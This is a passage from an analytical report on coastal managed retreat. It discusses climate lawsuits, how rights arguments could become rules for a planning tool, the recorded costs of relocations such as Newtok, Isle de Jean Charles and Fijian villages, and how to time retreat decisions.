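The elders appealed, and their notice of appeal, dated December 2025, is in the Federal Court of Australia's online case file, *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). Guenzler (2026), in *Traditional Owners continue fight for climate justice in Torres Strait*, reported the case's return to court in July 2026. The claimants' campaign page, the Australian Climate Case's *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, still described the appeal as under way in December.

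Both bodies accepted that the islanders had lost part of their culture, but they differed over whether the law provides a remedy. Courts can put a sum on such losses when they have a legal basis for it. In *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), Australia's High Court upheld an award of A$1.3 million for cultural loss to two Aboriginal peoples who had claimed under native title legislation. American law is also unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Teck Metals Ltd. v. Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation* (2026) describes a pending petition to the Supreme Court on whether pollution damages can cover the "felt loss of a cultural connection" to natural resources.

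Under *Billy*, delay alone may be a wrong, so a village ranked 212th on a funding list for ten years may have a complaint even if nobody ever refused it. *Pabai* shows the risk of relying on courts to remedy such delays. If judges leave funding choices to politicians, politicians have to set the limits before the tool runs.

### Who caused the danger

The responsibility argument is that people who did least to cause climate change shouldn't pay for its damage. The tribes' Supreme Court brief is a good test of this argument because it contains two versions of it.

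The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Suncor and ExxonMobil for allegedly misleading the public about the dangers of their products. The Makah, Kwigillingok, which Halong wrecked along with neighbouring Kipnuk, and eleven other tribes support Boulder because they want companies to pay for similar harm to their own lands. They estimate that tribes in Alaska and several western regions need about $8 billion to adapt. By 2024, the federal programme that helps tribes adapt had awarded those regions $288 million, or 3.6% of that. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because Alaska's $5.5 billion share of the need covers fifty years and the awards exclude disaster relief.

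Tribal organisations disagree about the case. The Coalition of Large Tribes (2026) filed a brief supporting the oil companies. According to its opponents' summary, the coalition warned that such lawsuits would interfere with tribes' authority over energy production on their own land. The Supreme Court's docket later marked the brief "to be corrected", and the Blackfeet Tribe, a member of the coalition, disavowed the brief's arguments. Alaska's acting attorney general also sided with the companies, according to Planetizen's *Who pays when a remote Alaska village can no longer stay?* (2026).

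The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes the justices as reluctant to call such suits unconstitutional but doubtful that the suits can succeed. When the Court took the case in February, it added the question of whether it has jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog), so it may not reach the main issue. A win for Boulder would only let the claims continue. The tribes would still have to prove deception, causation and damages, while Halong's evacuees need homes now.

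The other version, which takes up only a few lines of the brief, is the stronger one for a public funder. Many Alaska Native peoples used to move with the seasons. The federal government built schools at some of their seasonal camps and made children attend, which fixed the villages in places that are now flooding and eroding. This argument requires no estimate of anyone's share of global emissions. The same government now decides whether to pay to protect or relocate the villages, so the money looks more like a debt than a grant.

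Neither version helps much with ranking villages. Responsibility determines who owes money and perhaps how much, but it gives no basis for choosing among equally blameless villages. It also doesn't show that a wall is the right thing to buy. It supports a separate claim against whoever caused the harm, and a bigger total budget.

### Relocation guidelines and people who stay

The UN refugee agency, the Brookings Institution and Georgetown University produced the main international guidance on planned relocation in 2015, after consulting governments and experts. It treats relocation as a last resort. Under it, people at risk should be able to request relocation, challenge it in court and take part in planning it. The plan should at least restore their living standards and look after the community that receives them.

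Fiji turned similar ideas into national guidelines in 2018. They cover the decision to relocate, the planning, the move and the period afterward, when outside interest usually fades. Indigenous Fijian groups hold nearly 90% of the country's land in common and can't sell it, so a ministry can't simply buy a new site and often needs a second community to agree.

Relocation as a "last resort" is hard to program without a cost limit. A wall could technically protect most villages at some price, so a system that ignores cost would never recommend relocating them, while one that rules out protection whenever it costs more than a buyout would not be treating relocation as a last resort. Whoever adopts the guidance therefore has to state how much more than the cost of relocation the public will pay for protection before treating it as unavailable. That figure is a political choice and should be set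 in a published rule.

Research on people who stay shows why retreat shouldn't be the default. Jamero and colleagues (2017) studied four small Philippine islands that sank during an earthquake in 2013 and have since flooded at ordinary high tides. The local government offered relocation to the mainland, but most residents preferred to stay and raised their floors with coral stone or rebuilt on stilts. This is some of the best evidence available on how people respond to higher seas, because the change in water level was real and sudden. Farbotko and McMichael (2019) call the decision to stay "voluntary immobility" and describe Pacific islanders who would stay even at great risk, because leaving would end something they value more than safety.

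Others stay because they can't afford to leave. A census doesn't distinguish them from people who want to stay, so a tool can't infer a wish to stay from the fact that people haven't moved. The only good test is to offer people funded relocation and see who still declines. If the offer is poor, the test will overstate how many people want to stay.

### The case against these limits

Public money spent on one village can't be spent on people elsewhere, who may be in greater danger. Suppose a $20 million wall would prevent one expected death over fifty years in a village with good storm warnings, and the same money spent on cyclone shelters abroad would prevent forty. The people who would use the shelters may also be poor, Indigenous and blameless for climate change. They too have a right to life, and nobody asked for their consent before leaving them at risk. Because both groups have rights,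 the principle that rights outrank efficiency doesn't settle which group to protect.

Refusal can also be expensive for others. If 90 of a village's 100 households accept an offer and ten decline, the road, power line and water plant may still cost $400,000 a year, which raises the cost per remaining household from $4,000 to $40,000. Maintaining these services indefinitely would have a present cost of about $13 million at a 3% discount rate.

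People who decide to stay also put others at risk, including children, who have no vote, and rescuers, who have to fly into the storm. Halong killed at least three people, and the Alaska National Guard evacuated about 1,600.

People within a community also disagree, and a decision made in the community's name can be the decision of its most powerful members. A council of older landowners, for example, may refuse a move that young renters want. Even Kipnuk's 92% vote to leave overruled some people who wanted to stay.

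Protection may not last. The US Army Corps of Engineers built the Shoalwater Bay Tribe a barrier for $8.4 million in 2013, and three storms destroyed it. Storms also destroyed the replacement built in 2018. In 2022 the Corps began a much larger barrier with a budget of $40 million, which the sea is expected to overwhelm within about ten years. The tribe now wants to move, which would cost around $400 million, about eight times the combined figure for the first and third barriers.

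Together, these objections seem to defeat any unlimited right to protection. They are weaker against a right not to be moved without consent, which doesn't by itself require anyone to build anything. Services are harder to settle, because maintaining a road forever for ten households is unfair to other taxpayers, while stopping maintenance to make them leave is coercion. A reasonable compromise is to give the households whatever the country gives any remote settlement of that size, under a general rule that existed before the dispute.

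A power to evacuate people temporarily when a storm is coming would protect children and rescuers from the worst danger without ending the community. Leaving can also harm children. Paul told the Senate committee that Kipnuk's children were being bullied at their new schools, and that the village was at risk of losing its language. Disagreement within a community is a reason to let any household accept a funded move even if its council refuses. This may scatter the people the council is trying to keep together, but offering everyone a joint move first would reduce that risk.

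### Turning the arguments into rules

An optimiser can't weigh an argument, so each surviving one needs a form that a program can apply.

| Argument | Form | What the tool does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination and consent | Veto over removal | Excludes retreat until the people's own government has agreed | Doesn't oblige the funder to build a wall, and allows emergency evacuation |
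| Continuity of a country | Minimum guarantee for the country | Rejects any plan that leaves no habitable island | The national government chooses the islands |
| Rights to life, home and culture | Minimum guarantee for each place | Rejects any plan below a stated level of safety and services | The level must be affordable wherever it applies |
| Harm from delay, and the choice to stay or go | Required procedure | Holds back "retreat" or "unfunded" until residents have had notice, reasons, a funded offer to consider and a way to appeal | Doesn't guarantee a particular outcome |
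| Responsibility for the danger | Claim to compensation | Records the claim separately and leaves the ranking alone | Needs someone who is liable and can pay |

The procedure applies to Hemsby as much as to Kipnuk. Governments setting compensation should avoid both paying twice for the same loss and counting one payment against two different losses. For example, if an oil company pays a tribe for lost graves, a ministry shouldn't deduct that money from the grant for new houses.

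These forms also depend on one another, and a veto alone can backfire. For the village of 80 people, retreat costs $19.2 million and the dike $22.7 million. Suppose doing nothing would cost $21 million in flood damage, and raising the houses and building a storm shelter would cost $21.5 million, including the remaining damage.

| Rules in force | Cheapest permitted option | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
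| None | Retreat | $19.2m |
| Veto only | Do nothing | $21.0m |
| Veto and minimum safety level | Raised houses and a shelter | $21.5m |

With neither rule, the program would move the villagers without asking them. If they had only a veto, refusing to move would remove the cheapest option, and the program would choose the next cheapest, doing nothing, which would leave them unprotected. The minimum safety level rules that out. Applying both rules costs $2.3 million more than retreat, compared with $3.5 million more for the dike. If fifty such villages refused to move, the extra cost would be $115 million, and a ministry should calculate that total before it promises the guarantee to any of them.

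## Costing retreat from the record of real relocations

The $115 million bill for fifty villages that refuse to move is based on the assumptions that moving one person with an income of $40,000 costs $240,000, that the move happens at once, and that everyone ends up somewhere safe. The recorded cost of moves that governments have paid for ranges from under $4,000 to about $500,000 per person. Several of these moves took decades to arrange, and some of the people who moved now live in new houses full of mould.

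### Newtok's forty-year move

In the 1950s, a barge carrying materials for a school got stuck near the future site of Newtok, a Yup'ik village in western Alaska. The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs therefore built the school there, and families had to follow, although elders already knew the ground was unstable. In 1984, a consulting firm told the tribe that moving would probably cost less than holding back the Ninglick River, according to KTOO's *Although everyone has moved, Newtok’s relocation is far from over*.

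The tribe chose to move and chose the site, Mertarvik, which is on higher ground nine miles away. The land belonged to a federal wildlife refuge, and the exchange took from 1996 to 2003. The first residents moved in 2019 and the last in late 2024. An investigation by ProPublica, *The Washington Post* and KYUK, a radio station in Bethel, Alaska, puts the expected cost at more than $150 million for nearly 300 people, or about $500,000 per person.

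Dozens of grants from at least seven federal agencies paid for the move, and a seven-member village council had to coordinate them. The BIA committed more than $6 million to roads without arranging for water pipes underneath, so no house has a flush toilet or a shower. The power plant can't meet demand in winter, and sewage has backed up into the school basement.

The quality of the houses depends on who built them. An inspector hired by KYUK gave high ratings to 14 homes designed by a research centre for cold-climate housing and 15 built by the regional housing authority. He found that the other 17, built by a contractor working for the village council, were deteriorating fast and might cost more to repair than they had cost to build. He examined only seven houses in all, but the contractor's 17 share the same design. The tribe's lawyer denies that they are deteriorating.

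KTOO describes two neighbours in Mertarvik. Xavier Paniyak's asthma has eased since he moved from a mouldy house in Newtok to a housing authority house. Next door, Frieda Carl lives with 14 other people in a four-bedroom house built by the contractor and runs three air purifiers because of the mould.

A federal housing official told the reporters that his agency didn't have to inspect the contractor's houses because its grant went directly to the tribal government. That takes tribal self-determination too far, since a council can choose its own builder and still have a federal engineer check the foundations. Federal auditors have repeatedly recommended more technical help for small tribes.

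### Checking the total

Nobody has a reliable total for the cost of relocating Newtok. In KYUK's *Digging into Newtok’s relocation to Mertarvik*, the reporter Emily Schwing says she tried and failed to find one. Federal records list both money the government has committed and money it has spent, and she couldn't establish how each agency reported the two. The figures she found ranged from $47 million to $300 million, or $157,000 to $1 million per person.

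*A Phased Approach to Village Relocation*, a guide for other Alaskan villages, can help narrow this down by pricing each stage of a move, mostly in 2018 dollars. The figures up to and including the airport are based on actual costs, nearly all from Newtok, and the last two rows are estimates.

| Stage | People at the new site | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, site, planning, first access roads | 0 | $25.2m | $25.2m |
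| Shelter, first houses, roads and power | 35 | $18.7m | $43.9m |
| More houses, temporary school, water plant, landfill | 100 or more | $19.5m | $63.4m |
| Airport, fuel storage, telephones | 200 or more | $35.0m | $98.4m |
| Remaining houses, permanent school, piped water | 350 or more | $62.5m | $160.9m |
| Cleaning up the old village | 350 or more | $10.0m | $170.9m |

The $47 million figure can't be the whole cost, because the stages up to the airport already come to twice that. It may leave out some grants or some years. The $300 million figure would be right only if nearly everything cost more than the guide estimates, even after inflation. In 2024 prices the guide's total is about $214 million, or roughly $610,000 for each of 350 people, so the commonly reported $150 million is more likely to be too low than too high.

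The move cost about as much as its original budget in real terms, but the residents still have no running water. In 2018 the Denali Commission, a federal agency that serves rural Alaska, estimated the cost at $120 million, according to High Country News' *Can $25 Million Preserve an Alaskan Town Sinking Into the Tundra?* (2023), although one of the commission's co-chairs had seen estimates above $300 million. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so $120 million in 2018 is equivalent to about $150 million in 2024.

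### Isle de Jean Charles

Isle de Jean Charles, on the Louisiana coast, has shrunk from more than 22,000 acres to about 320. *Isle de Jean Charles Resettlement*, by LOCD, the state office that ran the move, reports that 37 households have resettled since August 2022 at The New Isle, 40 miles north. The state spent $48 million, including $11.7 million for the land. That is $1.3 million per household, or about $520,000 per person if the households are of average American size.

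Some of that money paid for space for people who haven't moved there. The original plan called for more than 100 homes, which would have made the land and roads cost far less per household.

Who made the decisions is in dispute. The Jean Charles Choctaw Nation devised the plan to reunite its members in a community it would own and run. After the federal grant arrived in 2016, another tribe asked for its members on the island to be included, and the state opened the scheme to everyone who had lived there since a hurricane in 2012. The tribe's chief, Deme Naquin, complains in Floodlight's *They moved to escape climate disaster. It might happen again* that the Jean Charles Choctaw Nation was then "pretty much pushed away". Mathew Sanders, who led the project for the state, replies that residents had said they didn't want either tribe to represent them.

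Both accounts could be true. The state offered each household a voluntary choice, and 78% ranked the site first or second, but the tribe never got the collective decision it wanted. A tool that recorded only household acceptances would classify the relocation as a success.

Three years after moving in, residents told Floodlight about rain coming through doors, leaking showers, flooded yards and broken appliances. The state says the homes stand above the level of a 1-in-500-year flood and that contractors dealt with every fault reported under warranty. Without an independent inspection like the one in Mertarvik, it is hard to tell how common the faults are. Sanders partly blames a rule that the state had to spend the money by 2021 or risk losing it.

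Costs continued after the move. When the warranties ran out, residents became responsible for repairs, and the State of Louisiana's *NDR Substantial Amendment 8* acknowledges difficulty in keeping the homes affordable for them. The state had declared the island unsafe and barred participants from living there, but according to the journalist Tristan Baurick, it then put millions into the access road and recreational fishing facilities. A model that removes every asset below the retreat height would count savings that Louisiana didn't make.

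### Voting to move and then waiting

Before Typhoon Halong struck in October 2025, Kipnuk was planning to protect itself where it stood, as Bohrer and Aoun Angueira report in *Alaska Native villages have few options and little US help* (2025). By the following March, more than 92% of the members the tribe could reach had voted to move. The tribe reached 662 of 799 eligible adults, according to KTOO's *Kipnuk votes to relocate following devastation from Halong*, so about 76% of all eligible members supported the move even if everyone it missed was opposed.

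The vote was a strong mandate, but people cast it while displaced, a few months after losing their homes. If a tool had stored Kipnuk's preference in September 2025, it would have been out of date by spring.

Kwigillingok, a village of about 400, had wanted to move for years, and its residents had voted to do so by early February, according to KTOO's *Kipnuk confronts hard choice on relocation after last year’s devastating storm* (2026). They hope to build 27 miles inland and keep using the old site for seal hunting and fish camps. Michigan Public's *Houses floated away in this Alaska Native village* (2025) found no committed funding for the move.

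A year after the storm, few of the estimated 1,500 evacuees had returned. FEMA was helping nearly 200 households with rent, according to Planetizen, but that help expires in April 2027 unless the state wins an extension. *Kipnuk's rebuild nears new milestone a year after Halong* (Watson, 2026) describes crews repairing Kipnuk even though the village has voted to leave. *A Year After Floodwaters Swept Away an Alaskan Native Village* (Loginova, 2026) reports that both rebuilding and relocation had stalled in Kwigillingok. The public may therefore pay for temporary housing, repairs to the old village and construction of the new one, but a single price for retreat includes only the construction.

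At Newtok's cost per person, moving the roughly 1,100 residents of the two villages would cost $550 million. The BIA's relocation programme, created in 2022, has committed $115 million to 11 tribes.

Little may happen after a community chooses to move. For example, Nunapitchuk, a village of about 620 people, asked the US Army Corps of Engineers in 2018 for help finding a safer site. The village couldn't afford the cost share the Corps requires, and *Losing to the Mud* (Campbell, 2026) found no record of any relocation planning in response. The villagers have since picked a site about a mile uphill, but they are still waiting for help to move there.

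### Cheaper moves in Fiji and Panama

Vunidogoloa was the first village in Fiji to move away from an environmental hazard with government support, according to *Planned Relocation and Health*. Its people asked for help in 2006 and moved two kilometres inland in 2014. The move cost about US$500,000 for roughly 140 residents, or about $3,600 each. The villagers also contributed their own resources, so the full cost was somewhat higher.

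The early results were good. The Methodist Church's *Relocation revisited* (2014) reports that people kept their old neighbours and that each married couple got a house, where up to three families had shared one before. This is also the village where researchers found the better access to school and higher quality of life mentioned earlier.

Twelve years after the move, opinion is less settled. In April 2026 Sachida Nand, a member of a Fijian parliamentary committee, called Vunidogoloa a classic example of people "taken away from their livelihood" (FBC News' *Nand calls for better relocation outcomes for villages* (2026)). One politician's remark at a hearing is weaker evidence than a study, but the favourable findings came early, when the houses were new and any loss of fishing income might not yet have shown.

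Fiji's later moves have cost more. PMN's *The trauma remains* reports that families from Nabavatu lived in tents for almost six years after a cyclone made their land unstable. The new site is only about 800 metres from the old one. The Fiji Times' *5 year on, villagers still wait* puts the cost at $5.9 million in Fiji dollars, or about US$2.6 million, for 37 homes, an evacuation centre, a church, roads, drainage, water and power. That comes to US$70,000 per house, compared with $19,000 in Vunidogoloa. This first stage did not include another 48 families from the village.

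In Panama, about 300 Indigenous Guna families left the crowded island of Gardi Sugdub in June 2024 for Isber Yala, a new settlement on the mainland. The islanders had begun planning the move around 2010, and the government missed several completion dates. The houses, built on land the Guna already held in common, cost about $12 million, or $10,000 for each of roughly 1,200 people. A year later, families had more space and less fear of flooding, but the water supply was unreliable, health care was lacking, and some people had stayed on the island.

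These prices are low partly because the distances were short, the community already held the land, and nobody had to build an airport. But they also look low when a government leaves out the clinic, or when villagers contribute materials and labour that no ministry records.

### American buyouts

Buying houses one at a time is the most common form of managed retreat in the United States, and there is much more data on it. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties*, analysed 43,633 purchases that FEMA funded between 1989 and 2017. They compared counties that had used buyouts with those that hadn't, then compared neighbourhoods, approximated by postal code, within the counties that had.

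Counties with buyouts were richer and more densely populated on average. Within those counties, though, the purchases were in neighbourhoods with lower incomes, lower density, less education and greater racial diversity. Mach and colleagues suggest that running a buyout takes staff and money, which poor rural counties lack.

Economic models of the coast, including Lincke and Hinkel's, predict retreat in poor and rural places. The American record suggests that government is least likely to organise retreat in these places. If a tool assigns retreat to a poor rural county, residents may leave without assistance or be trapped in houses they can't sell.

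FEMA's data don't identify the owners, so the study can't show whether the people who left a diverse neighbourhood were white. It also describes neighbourhoods by their population in 2012–2016, although many of the purchases took place in the 1990s and may have changed who lives there. It covers only FEMA's programmes.

*Racial Inequities in the Federal Buyout of Flood-Prone Homes* (Elliott, Brown and Loughran, 2020) found that whiter areas had better access to buyouts but that acceptance was higher in neighbourhoods of colour. Young's more recent study, described earlier, found that an approved buyout led to far fewer extra moves in majority-Black neighbourhoods. The two studies may disagree because they measure acceptance differently, but the disagreement is still a good reason to record separately whether a place could apply, who received an offer and who accepted.

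Elliott and Wang (2023) traced nearly 10,000 American homeowners who took buyouts and found that most resettled within about 20 miles, and that their flood risk fell by almost two thirds on average. This is encouraging, since a short move can preserve jobs and friendships.

Projects are also slow, taking an average of 5.7 years from the disaster to the closing of the grant, although the owner may have sold well before that. Projects have also shrunk, from an average of 19 properties each in the first decade to seven in the last. Small projects save less on services than a plan that clears a whole floodplain.

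### What the better moves had in common

*Leaving Place, Restoring Home* (Bower and Weerasinghe, 2021), the most extensive survey of the field, identified 308 planned relocations in 60 countries but examined only 34 closely. *Are managed retreat programs successful and just?* (Ajibade and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 138 case studies of life after resettlement, using several standards of success. A project can meet one standard and fail another. The Isle de Jean Charles resettlement, for example, moved people to higher ground but did not reunite the tribe.

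Residents had real influence in most of the cases that researchers judge favourably. In Vunidogoloa, residents helped plan the village. In Mertarvik, the research centre's 14 well-rated homes include space for cutting fish, dressing moose and hosting large gatherings. A community-led move is still under way in Vidawa, Fiji. *Wellbeing outcomes in partial climate-related relocations* found that residents who had moved felt happier and safer, while those still at the old site were more anxious.

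Income matters as much as housing. *Health and wellbeing implications of adaptation to flood risk* reports that, among settlements built in Pakistan after the 2010 floods, those led by charities did better than those led by government agencies. The researchers attribute this to the charities' work on livelihoods, skills and education. A tool that counts a family as relocated once it has a house would not capture this difference.

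Experienced builders and independent checks also seem to help, judging by the contrast between the three groups of houses in Mertarvik. Choosing to move isn't enough by itself, since Newtok's people chose both to move and where to go, and many still got bad houses.

This evidence comes from a small and far from random sample of relocations. A village enters the record only if somebody found the money to move it, so communities like Nunapitchuk, which asked for money and got none, barely appear. Researchers and journalists return to the best-known moves, and reporters have more reason to visit when there are problems such as leaking houses.

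A relocation can also count as complete while the danger remains. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that families displaced by floods and moved to Khar Yalla, Senegal, in 2016 were still being flooded there, while a later project had rehoused other families elsewhere.

Few of these studies compare people who moved with similar people who stayed. The Vidawa comparison comes closest among the village cases, but it measures those left behind while the hazard still threatens them and their neighbours are leaving. The fair comparison for Newtok is with what the village would have become if people had stayed, not with the village as it was in 1980, because the river was taking about 70 feet of land a year. The bad houses in Mertarvik show that moving brought smaller benefits than it should have for the money, but they don't prove that staying would have been better.

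### Testing the factor of six

The European model sets the cost of retreat at six times local GDP per head. The recorded costs can be put on the same scale using national GDP per head, about $86,000 in the United States. For the two cases with only a household count, the table assumes 2.5 people per household in the United States and 4.5 in Fiji.

| Relocation | Cost per person | Multiple of national GDP per head |
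|---|---|---|
| Newtok, usual figure | $500,000 | 5.8 |
| Newtok, KYUK's range | $157,000–$1,000,000 | 1.8–11.6 |
| Isle de Jean Charles | $520,000 | 6.0 |
| Nabavatu | $16,000 | 2.4 |
| Vunidogoloa | $3,600 | 0.7 |
| Gardi Sugdub | $10,000 | 0.5 |

The American cases appear to support the factor of six when it is applied to national income per head. The model applies it to local income, however, and remote Alaskan villages produce far less per head than the country as a whole. If local income were $25,000, the rule would predict a cost of $150,000 per person, and the factor would have to be 20 to match what Newtok cost. Shipping, thawing ground and the short building season keep costs high regardless of what residents earn.

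In Fiji and Panama, by contrast, the rule overestimates the cost of relocation, by a factor of roughly nine for Vunidogoloa and eleven for Gardi Sugdub. Including donated labour and missing services in the records would close some of that gap, but probably not most of it. The uncertainty about Newtok alone spans slightly more than the range from 2 to 10 that Völz and colleagues tested.

Buying out a single home costs much less. Young found that the average payment in neighbourhoods with a large white population was about $94,000, or $38,000 per person, which is less than half of national GDP per head. This excludes demolition and administration. It also excludes schools and clinics, because families move to towns that already have them. The model uses the same price for retreat whether people move separately or together.

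That choice can determine whether the village of 80 people, where the dike costs $22.7 million, is protected or relocated. Retreat is cheaper than the dike only if it costs less than about $284,000 per person. Scattered buyouts at $38,000 per person would cost $3 million, while a joint move at Newtok's price would cost $40 million, far more than the dike. If an optimiser recommended a joint move but priced it as scattered buyouts, the budget wouldn't cover what residents had been offered.

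A price per person also hides how much depends on the size of the village. A better formula is

cost of a joint move = F + v × N,

where N is the number of people, v is the cost that each one adds, and F is what the site needs however few people come, such as access roads, a power plant and an airport. Newtok's guide puts $25.2 million of spending before the first resident arrives. If half of its $171 million total were fixed, F would be about $85 million and v about $244,000.

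| People moving together | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $105m | $1.3m |
| 350 | $171m | $490,000 |
| 1,000 | $329m | $330,000 |

The half is only an assumption, and engineers would have to estimate F for each site. F would be small for a village that moves a kilometre up an existing road, which helps to explain Fiji's low costs, and very large for one that needs its own runway. Two communities can also reduce F by sharing facilities. Kipnuk's preferred site is about halfway to Chefornak, on land that Chefornak's village corporation owns, so a shared school or airport might save more than any change to the houses.

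## Choosing when to decide and when to announce

Moving a community together takes years to arrange, and Newtok's move took decades, so a government has to start planning long before the water arrives, when it knows least about how fast the sea will rise. As a result, it may move people who could have stayed. If it waits for better measurements, the move will usually cost more. Residents may then have to choose in the months after a disaster, which leaves little time for proper consent.

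Announcing a decision is a separate step from making it and can itself do harm. If a council declares that a village has forty years left, banks may stop lending on its houses that week. If the council says nothing, people will go on buying those houses without knowing how long it expects the village to last.

### When it pays to wait

In a hypothetical village, high and low sea-level rise are equally likely, and ten years of measurements will show which is happening. If the rise is low, a $20 million dike will protect the village for good. If it is high, the dike will last only ten years, and everyone will then have to leave. Moving the village costs $25 million today and $30 million in ten years, because incomes and property values grow by a little under 2% a year. The village could also spend $4 million on interim works that will last ten years, such as repairs to an old embankment.

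At a 3% discount rate, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice today | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat now | 25 | $25.0m |
| Dike now, then retreat if the rise is high | 20 + 0.5 × 30 / 1.03^10 | $31.2m |
| Interim works, then the right choice | 4 + (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30) / 1.03^10 | $22.6m |

Waiting is the cheapest choice as long as the interim works, plus any flood damage they fail to prevent, cost less than $6.4 million in total. If the works cost $4 million, flood damage of more than about $280,000 a year would make it cheaper to retreat now.

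The village also has to learn something by waiting. If the odds were still even after ten years, the cheapest choice would then be to retreat for $30 million, bringing the total to $26.3 million in present value, more than retreating today would cost. For waiting to be cheaper, the chance of a clear answer within ten years has to be above about 36%. Sea level fluctuates from year to year, so a decade of readings might not be enough to settle the question.

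The European model, which selects retreat at once on nearly all the coast where retreat is cheapest, leaves out this value of waiting.

*Optimal life-cycle adaptation of coastal infrastructure under climate change*, a study led by Ashmita Bhattacharya, takes it into account. Like the reinforcement learning program for Manhattan's seawalls, its program adapts to new measurements. It assigns a probability to each possible path of sea-level rise and updates the probabilities with new tide gauge readings. According to Penn State's *Coastal management model plays the long game against the rising tides*, this approach cost less than a fixed plan in scenarios based on Manhattan and Staten Island. When the researchers also counted the climate damage from carbon emissions, such as those from making concrete, the program acted earlier and more often.

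### Retreat at a trigger

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that starts the next step of a plan. *Managing retreat for sandy beach areas under sea level rise* (Setter, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to clear 1.7 kilometres of Sunset Beach in Hawaii by 2100. The government could buy every threatened property at once, buy each one when the erosion line comes within six metres of the house, or do nothing until the sea reaches the house.

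| Approach | Total cost | Cost to the public | Owners' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $207–333m | All of it | None |
| At the six-metre trigger | $62–89m | $37–85m | $5–25m |
| After damage | $53–73m | $10–48m | $24–43m |

Setter and colleagues favour the trigger because it costs only slightly more than waiting for damage and avoids most of the danger from collapsing houses. It also gained the most beach per dollar. Buying everything at once costs about four times as much, though it would immediately widen the beach by an average of 25 to 42 metres.

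Much of that fourfold difference is not a saving to society. In Hawaii the state owns the shore up to the highest wash of the waves, so as the sea advances, private land becomes public without the state paying for it. The longer the state waits, the less land it has to buy, and the owners bear the loss. The two slower approaches also assume that a reinforced coastal highway can stay in place until 2100. At the study's 3% discount rate for infrastructure, that delay cuts the present value of the cost of moving the road to about a tenth.

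The study also holds property values at their 2021 level, so it leaves out the growth that cancels much of the saving from delay in the European model. This probably explains much of why delay appears to cost so little in Hawaii and so much in Europe.

A trigger has to allow for the time a move takes. A simple rule is

trigger distance = years needed to move × yearly erosion + the most that one storm could take.

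If a move takes 15 years, the shore erodes by one metre a year and a bad storm could remove another five metres, the trigger should be at 20 metres. If the shore erodes by two metres a year, the trigger should be at 35 metres. The six-metre distance comes from a Hawaiian rule on when a building is "imminently threatened". It gives nearly 19 years' notice on average at the fastest erosion rate on record at Sunset Beach, 0.32 metres a year, but much less if erosion speeds up or comes in bursts. Setter and colleagues suggest that a distance based on local erosion rates might work better.

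Officials can also set a trigger too late because they trust a single forecast. In *Timing Managed Retreat for Robust Coastal Adaptation Strategies*, Hegde, Pollack and colleagues (2026) studied Hutchinson Island in Florida, where the usual response to erosion is to add sand to the beach. They tested rules for when to add sand and when to retreat, allowing for uncertainty about the future and tracking several objectives, including recreation, investment costs and storm damage. Only strategies that eventually triggered retreat met a benefit-cost threshold that the US Army Corps of Engineers commonly uses. Starting retreat a few decades earlier than previous methods recommend made the results more robust to uncertainty.

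Uncertainty can make a project fail a benefit-cost test that it would otherwise pass, even if the central forecast is right. Suppose adding sand brings $11 million in benefits and costs $10 million at the expected rate of erosion, a ratio of 1.1. The sand costs $8 million if erosion is slow and $16 million if it is fast. If both are equally likely, the expected cost is $12 million and the ratio falls to 0.92, because fast erosion adds more to the cost than slow erosion saves.

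In *New Analysis Shows Coastal Communities Can Benefit from Early Planning*, Mayor reports Hegde as saying that a typical Corps study considers only how often to add sand, such as more or less than ten times in fifty years. A study that doesn't include retreat as an option can't find the right time for it. Hegde also argues that having twenty years to plan instead of ten makes it much easier to get everyone to agree.

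This is consistent with the invented village, where waiting was the better choice, because the best time to retreat depends on the cost of interim measures. Sand is an expensive interim measure if the sea keeps washing it away, and the village would also have done better to retreat at once if its interim works had cost $7 million. Hutchinson Island is one case, and the same method could well give a later date for a place with cheaper defences.

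### Houses left to fall into the sea

The Outer Banks, a chain of barrier islands in North Carolina, are an example of retreat after damage. In late September 2025, five houses in Buxton fell into the sea within an hour (WMRA, *North Carolina officials push Congress to help take down at-risk Outer Banks*, 2025). By late October, recent losses had reached ten houses in Buxton and one in nearby Rodanthe (Insurance Journal, *NC Commissioner Meets With Residents After More Homes Fall into Ocean*, 2025).

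Owners had little reason to act before a collapse. Federal flood insurance helps cover damage after it happens but doesn't pay to demolish a house beforehand (WHRO, 2025). Dave Hallac, who runs the national seashore there, told WFAE (2024) that most owners would probably rather wait for the collapse and the insurance payment.

Suppose a house is insured for $250,000 and would cost $25,000 to demolish. A contractor told Coastal Review that clearing up a fallen house can cost its owner four times as much as demolishing it, and insurance doesn't cover the clean-up. Waiting for the house to fall therefore leaves the owner with up to $150,000 ($250,000 minus $100,000 for the clean-up), while demolishing it first costs the owner $25,000. A bill in Congress would let owners use up to $250,000 of insurance money to demolish or move a house before it falls.

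Moving a house can be fairly cheap. One Buxton owner told KEYT that his move would cost about $55,000, not counting the plot he had bought inland. In spring 2026 several owners were moving their houses back from the beach, according to E&E News' *Outer Banks village makes bid to save houses from the sea*. Another family tried to move theirs in 2025, but the bungalow collapsed before they could get a county permit.

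In the Hawaiian study, the low public cost of retreat after damage depends on the state making owners clear up the debris. On the Outer Banks, debris has spread for miles, and the National Park Service has cleared some of it. The emergency is also putting pressure on a state law that stops communities from building seawalls that would save houses but damage the beach. A community with no plan for retreat may end up building a seawall in haste.

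### Fairbourne and the year 2054

Fairbourne is a village of about 700 people in Gwynedd, north-west Wales, between an estuary and the Irish Sea. Much of it could lie below normal high tides within about fifty years. In 2013 Gwynedd Council adopted a shoreline management plan for the west coast of Wales. According to MACC Hub's *Fairbourne Coastal Risk Management Learning Project*, the policy for Fairbourne was to hold the existing line of defence until 2025, realign it between 2025 and 2055, and then stop intervening.

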